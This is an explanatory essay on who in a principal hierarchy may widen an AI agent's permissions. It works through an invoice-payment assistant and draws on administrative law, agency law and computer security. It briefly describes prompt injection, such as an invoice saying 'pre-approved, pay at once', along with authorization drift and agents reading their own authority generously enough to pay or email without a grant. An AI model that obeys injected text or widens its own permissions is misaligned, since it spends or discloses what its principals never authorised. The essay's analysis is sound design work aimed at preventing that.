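# Which level of a principal hierarchy may expand what an AI system is permitted to do

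## What it means to widen or narrow an AI system's authority

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that pursues a goal by choosing its own steps and carrying them out with tools that can search files, run code, send messages or move money. Most agents take instructions from several parties. A developer trains the model and sets rules for every use of it, a business builds the model into a product and adds its own rules, and a user types a request. This ranked set of parties is usually called the principal hierarchy, where a principal is someone whose instructions the system acts on.

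Software now occupies the lower levels of the hierarchy as well. A lead agent often gives parts of a job to subagents, which are other AI agents that it starts or directs. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes five layers: the human user, the organisation that deploys the agent, the lead agent, its subagents, and the tools they call. It puts the user at the top, as the source of legitimate authority. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, ranks the businesses that build on those models above the users. Each order makes sense for some resources, since a company has the final say over its bank account and a person over her own mailbox.

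Tools sit at the bottom of the hierarchy, but their output enters the same stream of text from which the model takes its instructions. A stranger can therefore leave instructions for an agent in an inbox it reads. Prompt injection is text in a web page, file, message or tool result that an AI system wrongly treats as an instruction. Surapani and colleagues describe it as untrusted content taking on the user's authority.

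### An assistant that handles invoices

Suppose a company gives its accounts staff an AI assistant and lets it read invoices, draft payments and issue payments up to €500 in total. An employee hands it a folder of invoices and asks for drafts only. The lead agent, which deals with the employee, passes the drafting to a subagent. One invoice contains the words "pre-approved, pay at once".

Suppose also that the assistant has a bank login that allows payments of any size. It then has the ability to pay €50,000, but the company's permission stops at €500. A permission is an action, or a class of actions within stated limits, that the system may take. For this folder, the assistant has no permission to pay at all, because the employee asked for drafts. Authority is what a party is entitled to permit or order. The company has the authority to change the €500 limit, but the assistant does not,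 even though it holds the login.

People often confuse what a system can do with what it is permitted to do, and badly built software fails to separate them. Bucci and Lu, in *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, warn that without access controls, a system acts to the limit of what it can do. Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, describe how this happens even with controls in place. An instruction to send one summary to Alice becomes a credential for sending mail, and the mail service checks only that the credential is valid. In the invoice case, "drafts only" becomes a login to the payment system, and the bank checks that the login is valid, but nothing checks whether the system is limited to drafts.

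A party can also have authority without the ability to act. *AuthorityLens* (2026) includes a set-up in which one party can only request payments and another can only approve them, so the approver decides whether money moves but cannot move any.

Bucci and Lu hold that a system exercises authority when its operations commit resources or change the state of its surroundings, but not when it gives advice, even though advice influences decisions. The difference between drafting a payment and making one is therefore important, but it isn't always clear. If the company's payment software sends out every saved draft at midnight, a system that saves a draft has made a payment. For this reason, Wei and Xiong want permissions to name effects (money spent, data disclosed and to whom) rather than the tools that cause them.

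### What each party can add and remove

A grant is an act by which a party with authority gives another party a permission. Widening is any change that permits the system to do something it was not permitted to do before, and narrowing means passing on or keeping only a subset of the permissions held. Some changes do both. For example, the company might raise the payment limit to €800 but require a manager's signature on every payment. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) calls this a lateral reconfiguration. It still counts as a widening, because the system may now make a €700 payment if a manager signs it.

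The company can add whatever lies within its own rights, which do not include a supplier's bank account, and it can remove anything it has given. Its €500 limit is a ceiling, meaning a limit set at a higher level that no lower level can lift. (The model's developer stands above the company and has ceilings of its own.)

The employee can presumably take back the restriction she has just imposed and tell the assistant to pay, up to €500. She cannot raise that limit unless the company has made doing so part of her job. She can also give the assistant access to things of her own. If a receipt is missing, for example, she can let the assistant search her mailbox. She can grant this permission without first receiving it from the company, though company policy may forbid her to use her mailbox that way.

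The lead agent can narrow a subagent's authority considerably, for example by giving it only three of forty invoices and withholding the payment tool. It cannot add authority because, as Bucci and Lu put it, an automated system generates no authority of its own and can only exercise what a principal has granted. It can still widen authority by accident. Suppose the employee does want payments made, and the lead agent starts two subagents and tells each that it may spend up to €500. Neither has received more authority than the lead agent had, but together they can spend €1,000. Wei and Xiong make the same point with two agents that are each allowed one purchase and so make two. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) prevents this by requiring that the budgets of subagents working at the same time add up to no more than what remains of the parent's budget.

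The subagent depends on the lead agent to pass on the employee's limit. If the lead agent writes only "process these invoices", the limit is lost without anyone deciding to lift it. This is authorization drift, the weakening or loss of a user's limit as a task passes from agent to agent. A subagent that carries out any order within its general rules will not catch the loss. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) describes this behaviour using a term from the study of organisations, the "zone of indifference", and argues that as chains of delegation lengthen, a wide zone lets small misunderstandings travel down them. The subagent can do less than its permission covers or ask for more permission, but it cannot expand its permission itself.

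The invoice can neither add nor remove permissions. An invoice marked "disputed, do not pay" has no more authority than one marked "pay at once", though a sensible assistant would report either to the employee as information. A document can affect what the assistant may do if someone higher up has given it that role. If the company's rule is to pay any invoice on the finance department's approved list, the list determines which invoices the assistant may pay, but the permission comes from the company's rule.

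### Four ways a permission can grow

The simplest way to widen an AI system's authority is for a party higher in the hierarchy to grant it more. If the company raises the total to €800, the assistant may do more because the company has the authority to allow it. Designs that forbid agents to widen any authority still need such grants, because real tasks outgrow their original limits. When an agent further down the chain needs broader authority than its parent agent can give, *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* has the system obtain a new grant from an independent authority. OpenAI requires its models to stay within the scope agreed for a task until the original user or developer approves a wider one, even if going further seems to benefit the user.

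A default, by contrast, is a rule that applies until a lower level entitled to change it does so. Had the company's rule been "prepare drafts unless the employee asks for payment", the employee's request would permit payment without anyone going back to the company. The authority would still come from the company, which exercised it in advance. Such defaults are common in model behaviour. In OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a user who asks for a mocking "roast" can generally set aside the standing policy against abuse. OpenAI also separates defaults that context alone can shift, such as tone, from those that only an explicit instruction can shift, such as truthfulness. The difference would matter a great deal for payments, because if context alone were enough, the system might pay a supplier when an employee had only mentioned that the supplier was getting impatient.

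A generous reading of a request can widen an agent's authority without changing any rule. The employee writes "get these invoices off my desk by Friday", and the lead agent takes this to include paying them. The agent might be right, since requests in ordinary language nearly always leave out steps the speaker would accept, and an agent that refused to infer any of them would be useless. Surapani and colleagues point to requests such as "triage these tickets", which express a goal but give software nothing to check an action against. OpenAI asks models to consider the spirit of an instruction as well as its letter, but within limits. A model may help a user think through trouble with a colleague, but may not write to that colleague on its own initiative. I think this is the hardest of the four routes to police, because the same words can lead an agent to infer a permission correctly or by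 mistake.

The invoice contains only an unsupported claim of authority from below. Wei and Xiong give the example of a document with the line "also copy Bob", which they describe as data attempting to act as authority. Such a claim can also come from inside the system, as when a subagent reports, in good faith or not, that the employee has approved payment. In the design of *AGENTCAP* (2026), agents may exchange messages freely, but a message gives its recipient no new access. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) states as a rule that an earlier agent's output is not proof of authorisation.

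If the finance director did approve the invoice last week, the assistant may pay it, subject to the other limits. Her approval gives the assistant that permission, whether or not the invoice mentions it. Someone has to ask the director or check her records to find out whether she approved it.

### Why rank in a conflict does not settle who may widen

OpenAI presents its chain of command as a way of deciding which instructions apply when they conflict. Roughly, the instruction from the higher level takes precedence. This rule does not determine who may widen an AI system's authority.

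The employee's "drafts only" limit still applies, even though the company ranks above the employee and has said that the assistant may issue payments. The company has given a permission, not an order, and the assistant can leave a permission unused without disobeying anybody. The two instructions therefore do not conflict, and there is no need to choose between them by rank. If the higher instruction simply overrode the lower one, the assistant could carry on paying despite the employee's limit, which nobody wants.

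Cases where the higher level has said nothing are harder. Suppose the employee notices that a supplier's bank details look odd and asks the assistant to email the supplier about them, but the company has never mentioned email. Again, no instructions conflict, so there is no need to decide which level prevails. But if the assistant sends the message, the employee's instruction has added a permission that no higher level expressly granted.

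Whether she could add it depends on how the system treats the company's silence. Shajari's scheme and OpenAI's *Model Spec* both rank the company above the employee, but they differ on this point. In Shajari's scheme, the system denies any consequential action under its control that nobody has explicitly permitted, so the email has to wait for the company's permission. The *Model Spec* sets fixed rules and leaves all remaining power to the developer and the user, so the employee's request would normally be enough.

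Instructions also imply something about actions they don't mention. OpenAI counts a clash with the implied intent of a higher instruction as a conflict. In one of its examples, a developer has set the model up as an agent for a recipe app, and a user asks for the latest sports news. The model should decline, although the developer never mentioned sports. Similarly, the role of "accounts assistant" probably covers writing to suppliers, but somebody has to judge whether it does, and that judgment again leaves room for a generous reading.

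### Two simple answers

One answer is that lower levels may only narrow an AI system's authority. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, describes work by Zhu and Wang in which the user's stated intent serves as a session-long policy that can reduce but never add to what the agent's credentials allow. Wei and Xiong prove, under stated assumptions, that delegation in their model only narrows authority. This rule is attractive because nobody has to judge whether a subagent's story is believable, since no story can expand anyone's authority. The drawback is that the company must have anticipated the supplier email, or the employee has to ask for a new grant. Under a strict version, in which each later message can only narrow authority further, she could not even take back her own "drafts only" instruction.

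The other answer is that lower levels may widen the assistant's authority up to a ceiling. The employee can then turn on payments when she needs them and authorize an email nobody planned for. But this relies more on the ceiling being complete. A ceiling that covers only the €500 limit would not stop the assistant from sending the company's supplier list to a stranger. "Lower levels" is also too broad, because the employee, the subagent and the invoice all rank below the company, and only the employee should be able to widen the assistant's authority.

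The two answers differ less than they seem to. Both forbid the subagent and the invoice to lift the €500 limit. When the employee says "go ahead and pay", one can describe her as widening the assistant's permission from drafts to payments, or as letting it use part of what the company granted at the start. Both descriptions are accurate because the assistant has an outer limit set by the company and a separate limit for this task. *Agent libOS* (2026) keeps such limits apart. A broad standing capability cannot exceed a narrow limit on the task, and a permissive task description cannot create access that nobody granted. It is still disputed who may change the task limit while the outer limit stays fixed, and what an agent should do when the outer limit does not cover an action.

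## How law treats delegates who enlarge their own powers

Courts have dealt for centuries with delegates who exceeded their authority. Two bodies of law bear on who may widen an AI system's authority. Public law governs the powers of ministers, agencies and other parts of the state. The law of agency, a part of private law, governs people who act for others, such as company managers and estate agents. Both let delegates widen their own powers to some extent, on conditions that judges have worked out case by case.

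### Law as a chain of authorisations

In 1923 the Austrian jurist Adolf Julius Merkl published the first systematic version of a theory of law as a series of levels. Paulson (2013), in *Ce que nous apprend la Stufenbaulehre sur le concept de droit*, notes that Merkl's better-known colleague Hans Kelsen adopted the whole theory. A constitution sets out how a parliament may make statutes. Statutes allow ministers to make regulations, and officials and judges apply both to individual cases, for example by ordering someone to pay a tax. At each level, a rule is valid only if a higher rule authorised someone to make it.

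On this account, nobody can create authority just by announcing it. Kelsen uses the Ten Commandments as an example in *The Dynamic Aspect of Law*. God issued them on Mount Sinai, but that makes them binding only if people ought to obey God's commands, a separate rule that believers already accept. A text also cannot establish its own rank. The US Constitution states that it is the supreme law of the land, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Pure Theory of Law* points out that any document could contain that statement. Likewise, an invoice marked "pre-approved, pay at once" does not establish that anyone with authority approved it.

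In *The nature and development of constitutional adjudication* (1929), Kelsen argued that nearly every level both applies the law above it and creates new law for the level below. This differs from attenuation, in which each level holds only part of what the level above it holds. A constitution, for example, contains no speed limits but authorises a parliament to set them. Discretion shrinks with each step down, so a legislature has a great deal and an official who enforces a court order has hardly any. A lower level can therefore permit things that no higher level considered, provided that a higher rule has given it that job. In the same way, the employee who wants the assistant to email a supplier can permit it if the company has put her in charge of dealing with suppliers.

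Today's constitution may have been authorized by an older one, but the chain ends at the first constitution, which had nothing above it. Kelsen held that anyone who treats the law as binding presupposes that people ought to follow that first constitution, and he called this presupposition the basic norm. It holds only while people by and large obey the legal order. After a successful revolution, lawyers presuppose a new basic norm, whereas a failed revolution is high treason under the old one. This applies only to the replacement of a whole constitution, so an official who oversteps a statute while the constitution stays in force gains no legal power by getting away with it.

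### Acting outside a power and handing it on

Lawyers call an act outside a legal power ultra vires, Latin for "beyond the powers", and a court can declare it invalid. Statute allowed the council in Fulham, in west London, to provide wash-houses where residents could wash their clothes. When the council began washing the clothes for them, an English court ruled in 1921 that it had no power to run a laundry, even though nobody had forbidden it to. A body that gets its powers from statute does not have a power if the statute is silent about it, and Shajari's scheme treats silence the same way for AI systems. However, the House of Lords had accepted in 1880 that such bodies may also do what is reasonably incidental to the things a statute authorises.

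Kelsen distinguished misusing a power from acting without one. In his examples, an agency violates its statute if it takes someone's property without paying the full compensation the statute requires. But if it takes a city apartment building under a statute about farmland, it has no statutory authority for the act, even though it cites a statute. He admitted that the distinction is not sharp.

A person who holds a power is not necessarily allowed to delegate it. The traditional maxim is *delegatus non potest delegare* ("a delegate may not delegate further"). Willis argued in *Delegatus Non Potest Delegare* (1943) that this is only a presumption about how to read statutes. When a statute gives a decision to a named authority, a court begins by reading the word "personally" after the name. One reason is that judges should not add words to a statute without good grounds. Another is that a law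 allowing A to interfere with a citizen's rights does not allow B to do so. Parliament may also have chosen A for some special aptitude. If the statute's language, scope or purpose indicates that delegation is allowed, the court instead reads in "or any person authorized by it".

Willis found that courts weigh the value of having the named authority decide against the need to get the work done. In 1880 English judges allowed an inspector to send someone else to buy food samples, because inspectors had many other duties and the law would otherwise achieve little. In 1936 a court refused to let the General Medical Council delegate the disciplining of dentists to a committee, although that would have been faster. The presumption against delegation is strong when a private person picks an agent, but weak when a statute names a "Minister of Justice" and everyone knows that some unknown subordinate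 will decide. Willis concluded that courts had allowed delegation in most cases involving modern government.

If the named authority keeps enough control, it has not delegated anything, and a court does not need the presumption. Willis's examples suggest that very little control can be enough. A county council that licensed cinemas only on condition that they show no film without a certificate from the British Board of Film Censors had delegated its power to the Board, but a council that could waive the condition had not. A local authority delegates its power if it lets a committee decide cases and merely report the number each quarter. But if the committee decides a case and the authority then approves the decision, there is no delegation, even if the authority makes no enquiries before approving. A person who clicks "approve" on each of an AI system's payments without reading it might pass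 this test, which is a reason to doubt whether the test would protect anybody.

### Officials, agencies and outsiders

The English law on officials goes back to *Carltona* (1943), in which the owners of a food factory challenged its requisition by a civil servant. They objected that the power belonged to a minister, who had never looked at the case himself. The Court of Appeal upheld the requisition. Lord Greene reasoned that ministers have too many functions to attend to each one, and that they answer to Parliament for what their officials do.

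Lawyers disagree about whether officials who make decisions for a minister under the Carltona doctrine are exercising delegated power. Molot (2018), in *The Carltona Doctrine and the Recent Amendments to the Interpretation Act*, describes the doctrine as a special exception for ministers to the maxim that a delegate may not delegate. The public-law scholar Paul Daly argues in *Escape from Carltona?* (Administrative Law Matters, 2020) that there is no delegation, because in law the official's decision is the minister's own. On his view, nobody needs to ask how much power the minister passed on. In *AI and Public Law* (2025), Philip Sales, a judge of the UK Supreme Court, calls the arrangement a form of delegation that differs from the usual legal kind. An AI agent that logs in with its user's password is in practice in a similar position to the official on Daly's view, because other systems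 cannot distinguish it from the user.

Some decisions are too serious to delegate. In 1973 a junior minister ordered the detention without trial of Gerry Adams, later the leader of the Irish republican party Sinn Féin. Adams was convicted of twice attempting to escape from lawful custody. In *R v Adams* (2020), the UK Supreme Court quashed the convictions because the Secretary of State had not considered the case personally. The legislation treated making a detention order and signing it as separate steps, and allowed junior ministers only to sign. The court also relied on the seriousness of detaining people, potentially indefinitely, and found no evidence that deciding each case personally would have overburdened the Secretary of State. The ruling supports the view that how far a power may be delegated depends on the stakes as well as the statute's wording.

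The British government considers the ruling mistaken and has asked Parliament to reverse it. According to a ministerial statement of November 2025, published by the UK Parliament, two clauses of the Northern Ireland Troubles Bill would treat junior ministers' detention orders, including those made in the past, as the Secretary of State's own. The bill was still before Parliament in May 2026, when a minister defended the clauses as a way to avoid endless legal disputes (Parallel Parliament, 2026). If it passes, Parliament will have widened the junior ministers' power decades after they used it. Parliament can do this because it stands above the ministers, who could not have widened their own power.

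Delegating a power to a body outside the government can also remove the duties attached to it. *Meroni* (1958) concerned a European Coal and Steel Community scheme to even out the price of scrap metal. The Community's executive, the High Authority, had left much of the work to two private-law bodies in Brussels. The High Authority would have had to give reasons for its decisions and defend them before the European Court of Justice, but the Brussels bodies did not. The Court held that the High Authority had therefore given them more power than it had itself, which no delegator can do.

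Removing a condition from a power widens it, even if nothing else changes. Suppose a company lets its lead agent make payments of up to €500 but requires a manager's signature on every payment over €200. If the lead agent gives a subagent the payment tool and the €500 limit but leaves out the signature requirement, it has granted more power than it had.

*Meroni* also ruled out delegating a wide discretion over policy. The Court relaxed this in 2014, in a case about short selling (selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less). An EU regulation allowed the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) to ban the practice in an emergency, and the United Kingdom objected that this gave ESMA too much discretion. Although deciding whether financial markets face a serious threat takes judgment, the Court upheld the power because the regulation set out when ESMA could act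 and whom it had to consult, its bans were temporary, and courts could review them. ESMA was also a public body, unlike the two Brussels bodies in *Meroni*.

American judges distinguish more directly between subordinates and outsiders. Congress had told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to decide which parts of their networks established telephone companies must share with competitors, and the FCC passed some of these decisions to state regulators. In *US Telecom v. FCC* (2004), a federal appeals court in Washington struck down that delegation. The court presumed that an agency may delegate to its own subordinates unless Congress has indicated otherwise, but held that it needs clear authorisation from Congress to delegate to outsiders. The court feared that if outsiders made the decisions, nobody could hold the right body to account, and that outsiders would pursue their own goals.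 It did allow agencies to use outsiders to gather facts or give advice.

Advice can have nearly the same effect as a decision. In 2025 the US Supreme Court upheld an arrangement in which a private company projects the costs of a telephone subsidy fund, and the FCC uses its figures to set what carriers must pay. The projections count as approved if the FCC does nothing for 14 days. The majority found it sufficient that the company was subordinate to the FCC, which could reject or change its figures. An AI system whose proposals take effect unless someone objects would operate under much the same arrangement, but its overseers would have far more proposals to check.

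### When a lower level may change a higher rule

A minister can sometimes amend an Act of Parliament without a new Act. British lawyers call the provisions that allow this Henry VIII clauses, after a king who claimed the power to legislate by proclamation. Kelsen's theory allows something similar, since a constitution can authorise a government to issue emergency decrees that replace or modify statutes. Such a decree has the same force as a statute only because the constitution gives it that force.

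A clause that lets ministers amend statutes would be dangerous if they could use it to extend the clause itself. The Legislative and Regulatory Reform Act 2006 lets ministers amend almost any statute to reduce the burdens that legislation imposes, but not the part of the Act that gives them this power. They also cannot use the power to amend the Human Rights Act 1998, impose taxes or create serious criminal offences.

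Courts read these clauses narrowly. The British government once tried to use one to limit legal aid to lawful residents. The statute allowed the Lord Chancellor to vary or omit the *services* for which legal aid was available. In 2016 the Supreme Court ruled that he could not use this power to exclude a group of *people*, and said that judges should resolve any real doubt about such a clause against the minister. In agency law, a delegate's reasonable reading of an unclear instruction can be enough to authorize what the delegate does, as described below.

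The European Union's general rule is Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets a legislative act authorise the European Commission to supplement or amend the act's "non-essential elements". The act must define the aims, content, scope and duration of the power. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which pass most EU laws together, can reserve the right to take the power back or to block a particular amendment before it takes effect. A company might similarly let employees change which suppliers the assistant deals with, while reserving the payment limit for itself. It would have to decide in advance which settings were essential, and lawyers have argued for years about what "essential" covers.

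Other rules let lower levels depart from a higher rule in one direction only. Under Germany's Collective Agreements Act, an employment contract may depart from a union agreement in the worker's favour, but may leave the worker worse off only if the agreement allows it. EU law on working time similarly sets minimum protections that member states may exceed. The employee's "drafts only" instruction works the same way, because she can add a restriction to the company's rules without asking anyone.

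These rules require judging the direction of a change, and there may be no scale for doing so. Extra holiday widens what the worker can claim but narrows what the employer can demand. Some bargains improve one term and worsen another. In 1999 Germany's Federal Labour Court refused to weigh a job guarantee against longer hours and lower pay because the two were not comparable. The lateral changes that Shajari describes for AI systems raise the same problem. In such cases the law judges each term separately, so a higher payment limit would still need the company's approval even if it came with an added signature requirement.

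### Who judges how far a power reaches

A limit on a delegate's power does little good if the delegate decides what the limit means. The US Supreme Court faced this problem in *City of Arlington v. FCC* (2013). A federal statute requires local governments to decide on applications for mobile phone masts within a "reasonable period", which the FCC had interpreted as 90 or 150 days, depending on the application. Two Texas cities argued that the FCC had no authority to interpret the provision. At the time, under the doctrine of *Chevron* deference, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute that it administered. The Court had to decide whether this deference still applied when the reading determined how much power the agency had.

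In City of Arlington v. FCC (2013), the Supreme Court majority held that courts should defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, even when the reading concerns the extent of the agency's own power. Antonin Scalia, who wrote the opinion, argued that there is no workable line between the extent of an agency's power and how the agency uses it, since any mistake can be described either way. He wanted courts to prevent overreach by strictly enforcing clear statutory limits. Chief Justice John Roberts replied in dissent that a court must first decide for itself whether Congress gave the agency the authority to interpret the provision. Scalia was probably right that the line is hard to draw, but this also supports giving no deference on either kind of question.

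The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now decide independently whether an agency has acted within its statutory authority, though they may find the agency's reasoning persuasive. A statute can still give an agency discretion, but the court determines the limits of that discretion.

An AI agent that takes "get these invoices off my desk by Friday" as permission to pay them is interpreting its own authority, and no judge reviews that interpretation before the payment goes out. Under the division of work in *Loper Bright*, the agent would choose how to carry out a task, while someone else would determine which actions the task allowed. This division is harder to apply to instructions in ordinary language, because someone has to interpret those too. A second AI model could do so and might also make mistakes, but it would not be trying to finish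 the task.

Kelsen asked how people should treat a defective act before a competent authority has ruled on it. A null act has no legal force from the start and anyone may ignore it, whereas an annullable act binds people until a competent authority sets it aside. Legal systems treat most defective acts of public bodies as annullable, because otherwise anyone could escape any law by claiming that it was invalid. Someone who believes an order is null can refuse to obey it, but risks punishment if a court later disagrees. People can disregard an order from someone who holds no public office without any legal procedure.

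The stranger's invoice fits the last case, and an assistant can ignore its instruction to pay without asking anyone. A lead agent that sends a subagent an order beyond the user's limits is more like a public body that has exceeded its powers. But the subagent should not follow the legal rule of obeying until someone annuls the order, because a court can order a tax refunded, while the company may never recover a payment to a fraudster. The subagent can also usually pause and ask with little trouble, an option Kelsen's citizen lacks.

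### Agents who act for private principals

The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a 2006 summary of US law by the American Law Institute, defines agency as a relationship in which one person agrees to act on another's behalf and under their control. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition in its tests of AI agents. An agent has actual authority to do something if she reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants her to do it.

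Actual authority depends partly on the agent's own understanding. If the principal gives unclear instructions and the agent reasonably misreads them, the agent has authority to do something the principal never wanted. The law puts this risk on the principal, who could have spoken more clearly. But the agent's reading must be one that a reasonable person in her position would reach, and it must rest on the principal's words or conduct. An agent who knows what the principal meant cannot rely on a more convenient reading.

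Actual authority includes implied authority to take steps that are necessary or incidental to the task. A manager whose employer tells her to sell a van may advertise it and let buyers test-drive it, although her employer mentioned neither. Her authority therefore extends beyond her explicit instructions, but she cannot sell a second van or accept shares in the buyer's company as payment. If her employer said "no test drives", she cannot infer permission for them, however useful they would be. The *Restatement*'s commentary also warns agents not to assume permission for crimes, for gifts of the principal's property, or for acts with significant legal consequences separate from the task.

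Under these rules, an employee's request to "deal with" some invoices would allow the assistant to sort them, check the sums and ask a colleague for a missing receipt. Whether it could also pay them is less clear, and would depend on how they had handled similar requests before and whether the assistant had reason to think she would want to be consulted. Once she had said "drafts only", the assistant could not pay them, even if a deadline was close or a supplier was impatient.

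An agent can also bind her principal without permission. Suppose a company tells its suppliers that a certain manager places its orders, but privately forbids her to spend more than €10,000. If she orders goods for €15,000 from a supplier who does not know of the limit, the company must pay. This doctrine, called apparent authority, protects outsiders who reasonably relied on what the *principal* led them to believe. The company can still hold the manager responsible for breaking her instructions, because apparent authority lets her bind the company but does not give her permission to exceed her limit.

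An agent cannot create apparent authority just by claiming to have it. In *Armagas v Mundogas* (1986), a shipping company's chartering manager had no general authority to agree to a three-year charter, and the other party knew this. He falsely told them that the company had approved this one. The House of Lords held that the company was not bound, because the only evidence of approval came from him. If the company had been bound, a dishonest agent could get around a limit on his authority by lying about having approval.

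Seven years later, in *First Energy v Hungarian International Bank* (1993), the Court of Appeal reached the opposite result on facts that look very similar. A customer knew that the manager of the bank's Manchester office could not approve a loan himself. The manager sent a letter that falsely implied head office had approved it. The court held the bank to the offer because the bank had put him in a position where customers would naturally learn of head office's decisions from him. The judges thought it unreasonable to expect customers to check with head office every time.

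The two cases are not easy to reconcile, but both courts looked at what the principal had done. This matters for subagents because they often learn of a user's approval only through the lead agent. A company that makes the lead agent the only channel for these approvals has put that agent in the position of the Manchester manager, and the subagent may have good reason to believe its report. But the report does not show that the user gave approval, and a system that can check the user's original message does not need to rely on the report.

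People who deal with the state get less protection. In *Federal Crop Insurance Corp. v. Merrill* (1947), a local committee told Idaho farmers that a federal agency would insure their wheat, although the agency's regulations excluded most of the crop. Drought destroyed the wheat, and the US Supreme Court refused to make the agency pay. Anyone who deals with the government has to find out whether an official is acting within her authority. The rule was hard on the farmers, but it stops officials from committing public money through promises they had no authority to make.

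An agent may appoint a subagent only if she has authority to do so, and she is then responsible to the principal for what the subagent does. The appointing agent directs the subagent's work, but the principal's instructions take priority over hers. If the lead agent in the invoice example were a person, a subagent who knew of the "drafts only" limit would have to respect it even after the lead agent told him to pay, but the rule doesn't help if he never learns of the limit.

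The principal can also approve an unauthorised act afterwards, which lawyers call ratification. The law then treats the act as if the agent had authority from the start. Ratification generally binds the principal only if she knew the important facts or chose to go ahead without them. She must accept the whole transaction, and she cannot ratify so late that it would be unfair to the other side. Because it requires knowledge, ratification here is stricter than in Willis's example, where a local authority approved its committee's decision without asking questions. Silence can amount to ratification if it gives others good reason to think that the principal agrees. An employee who notices that her assistant has paid an invoice and says nothing may have ratified the payment. The assistant would be rash to conclude that it may pay the next one, though in human dealings a habit of silent acceptance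 can support an agent's belief that she has authority.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

The *Restatement*'s commentary treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it, not as a legal agent, so agency law does not literally apply to software. Courts have nevertheless had to decide whether organisations must stand by statements their software generates. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger who had relied on its website chatbot's incorrect advice that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. In *Pintarich* (2018), by contrast, an Australian court considered a computer-generated letter that seemed to release a taxpayer from interest on his debt. A majority held that the tax office had made no such decision, because no official had gone through the mental process of reaching one. As with human agents, the customer could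 rely on what the business told him, but the citizen could not rely on what the government office told him.

Scholars disagree about how well public law can absorb automated decisions. A post from the Oxford Faculty of Law (2017) argues that existing US law can accommodate them, since governments have long relied on machines for tasks such as weighing and measuring. Bateman's *Algorithmic Decision-Making and Legality* (2019) is more sceptical, pointing out that public law by default makes a human responsible for the use of a statutory power and assumes that somebody can give clear reasons for it. Butler's *Algorithmic Decision-Making, Delegation and the Modern Machinery of Government* also finds serious difficulties in fitting algorithmic decisions into the law of delegation. The analogy with scales is especially weak for AI agents, because a scale does not choose its next step and an official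 can compare its reading with another scale's.

Courts also review most decisions after the fact. Adams waited nearly 47 years for a ruling that his detention order was invalid. Even a prompt review may be difficult when the decision came from an AI system. Sales explains that English courts normally review official decisions without oral evidence, expert witnesses or disclosure of documents, and rely on the public body to explain truthfully what it did. If the body used an opaque system, it may not know why the system reached its result, and a court might need experts to examine the software. He adds that automation can help if designers build in a good record of each decision. Such a record would show what an AI agent did and which grant it relied on, but it would not recover money the agent had already sent.

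The law can give human agents some latitude because they have something to lose. A person who claims authority she lacks is normally liable to the outsider who relied on her claim, and her principal can sue or dismiss her. An AI agent has no money to pay damages and no career to protect. In *Governing AI Agents*, the legal scholar Noam Kolt doubts that the usual remedies for human agents, which are incentives, monitoring and enforcement, will work well on AI systems that act so quickly and on such a scale. The people who build and deploy these systems remain liable, so they have a reason to set tighter limits in advance, but their liability gives the agent itself no reason to hesitate over a payment it may lack authority to make.

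The law of implied authority also assumes that the delegate can tell when she is unsure. Bucci and Lu note that rules for delegation have historically relied on people who could interpret an ambiguous instruction, ask what it meant or decline to act. They argue that automated systems do not replicate this judgment. That claim is too sweeping for current language models, which can do all three, though not reliably. They recommend that a system deny an action unless it has positively established that the action is authorised, even if the permission-checking service is down. For an AI agent, this would reverse the incidental-acts rule. The van's seller, for example, would need permission before offering a test drive.

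## How computer security passes authority from one program to another

The law leaves much to a delegate's judgment and corrects mistakes afterwards. Ordinary programs have no judgment, so computer security tries to prevent mistakes. A mechanism outside the program allows or blocks each action before the program takes it. Many of the rules that researchers now propose for AI agents come from this field, and some are fifty years old.

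### Least privilege and complete mediation

In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, listed eight principles for designing protection mechanisms. Least privilege means every program and user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. This limits the damage from an accident and leaves fewer programs to examine when somebody misuses a privilege. Complete mediation means the system checks every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because someone may have withdrawn the authority since.

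They also wanted systems to refuse access unless a rule permits it, because mistakes are then easier to notice. If a rule meant to grant access is faulty, it usually shuts somebody out, and that person complains, whereas a faulty rule meant to forbid access lets somebody in, and nobody may notice. This is probably the best argument for treating a company's silence as a refusal, as Shajari's scheme does.

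For the invoice assistant, least privilege means a subagent that only drafts payments gets no payment tool. Complete mediation means the payment service checks each payment against the employee's current limits instead of relying on a login from that morning.

Least privilege is harder to apply to an AI agent than to an ordinary program, because the permissions an agent needs depend on the plan it chooses. An assistant asked to total some invoices could add them up itself or send them to an outside analysis service. Wei and Xiong point out that giving the second plan exactly the permissions it needs would still grant too much, since the first plan discloses nothing. They want systems to compare plans by the authority each requires before working out permissions for any of them.

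### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a story, which Hardy called nearly true, about a program that destroyed a company's billing records. The company, Tymshare, sold time on its computers. Its customers used a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, and they could name a file to receive debugging output. Tymshare also wanted to know which language features people used, so the compiler wrote statistics to a file in its own directory, where Tymshare had given it permission to write files.

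The billing file was in the same directory. A customer learned its name and gave that name to the compiler as the file for debugging output. When the compiler tried to open the file for writing, the operating system allowed it because the compiler had a licence for the directory. The compiler then wrote debugging text over the billing records.

Tymshare had given the compiler its authority for collecting statistics, but the compiler used it for a customer who had no right to touch the billing file. Hardy used the term "confused deputy" for a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

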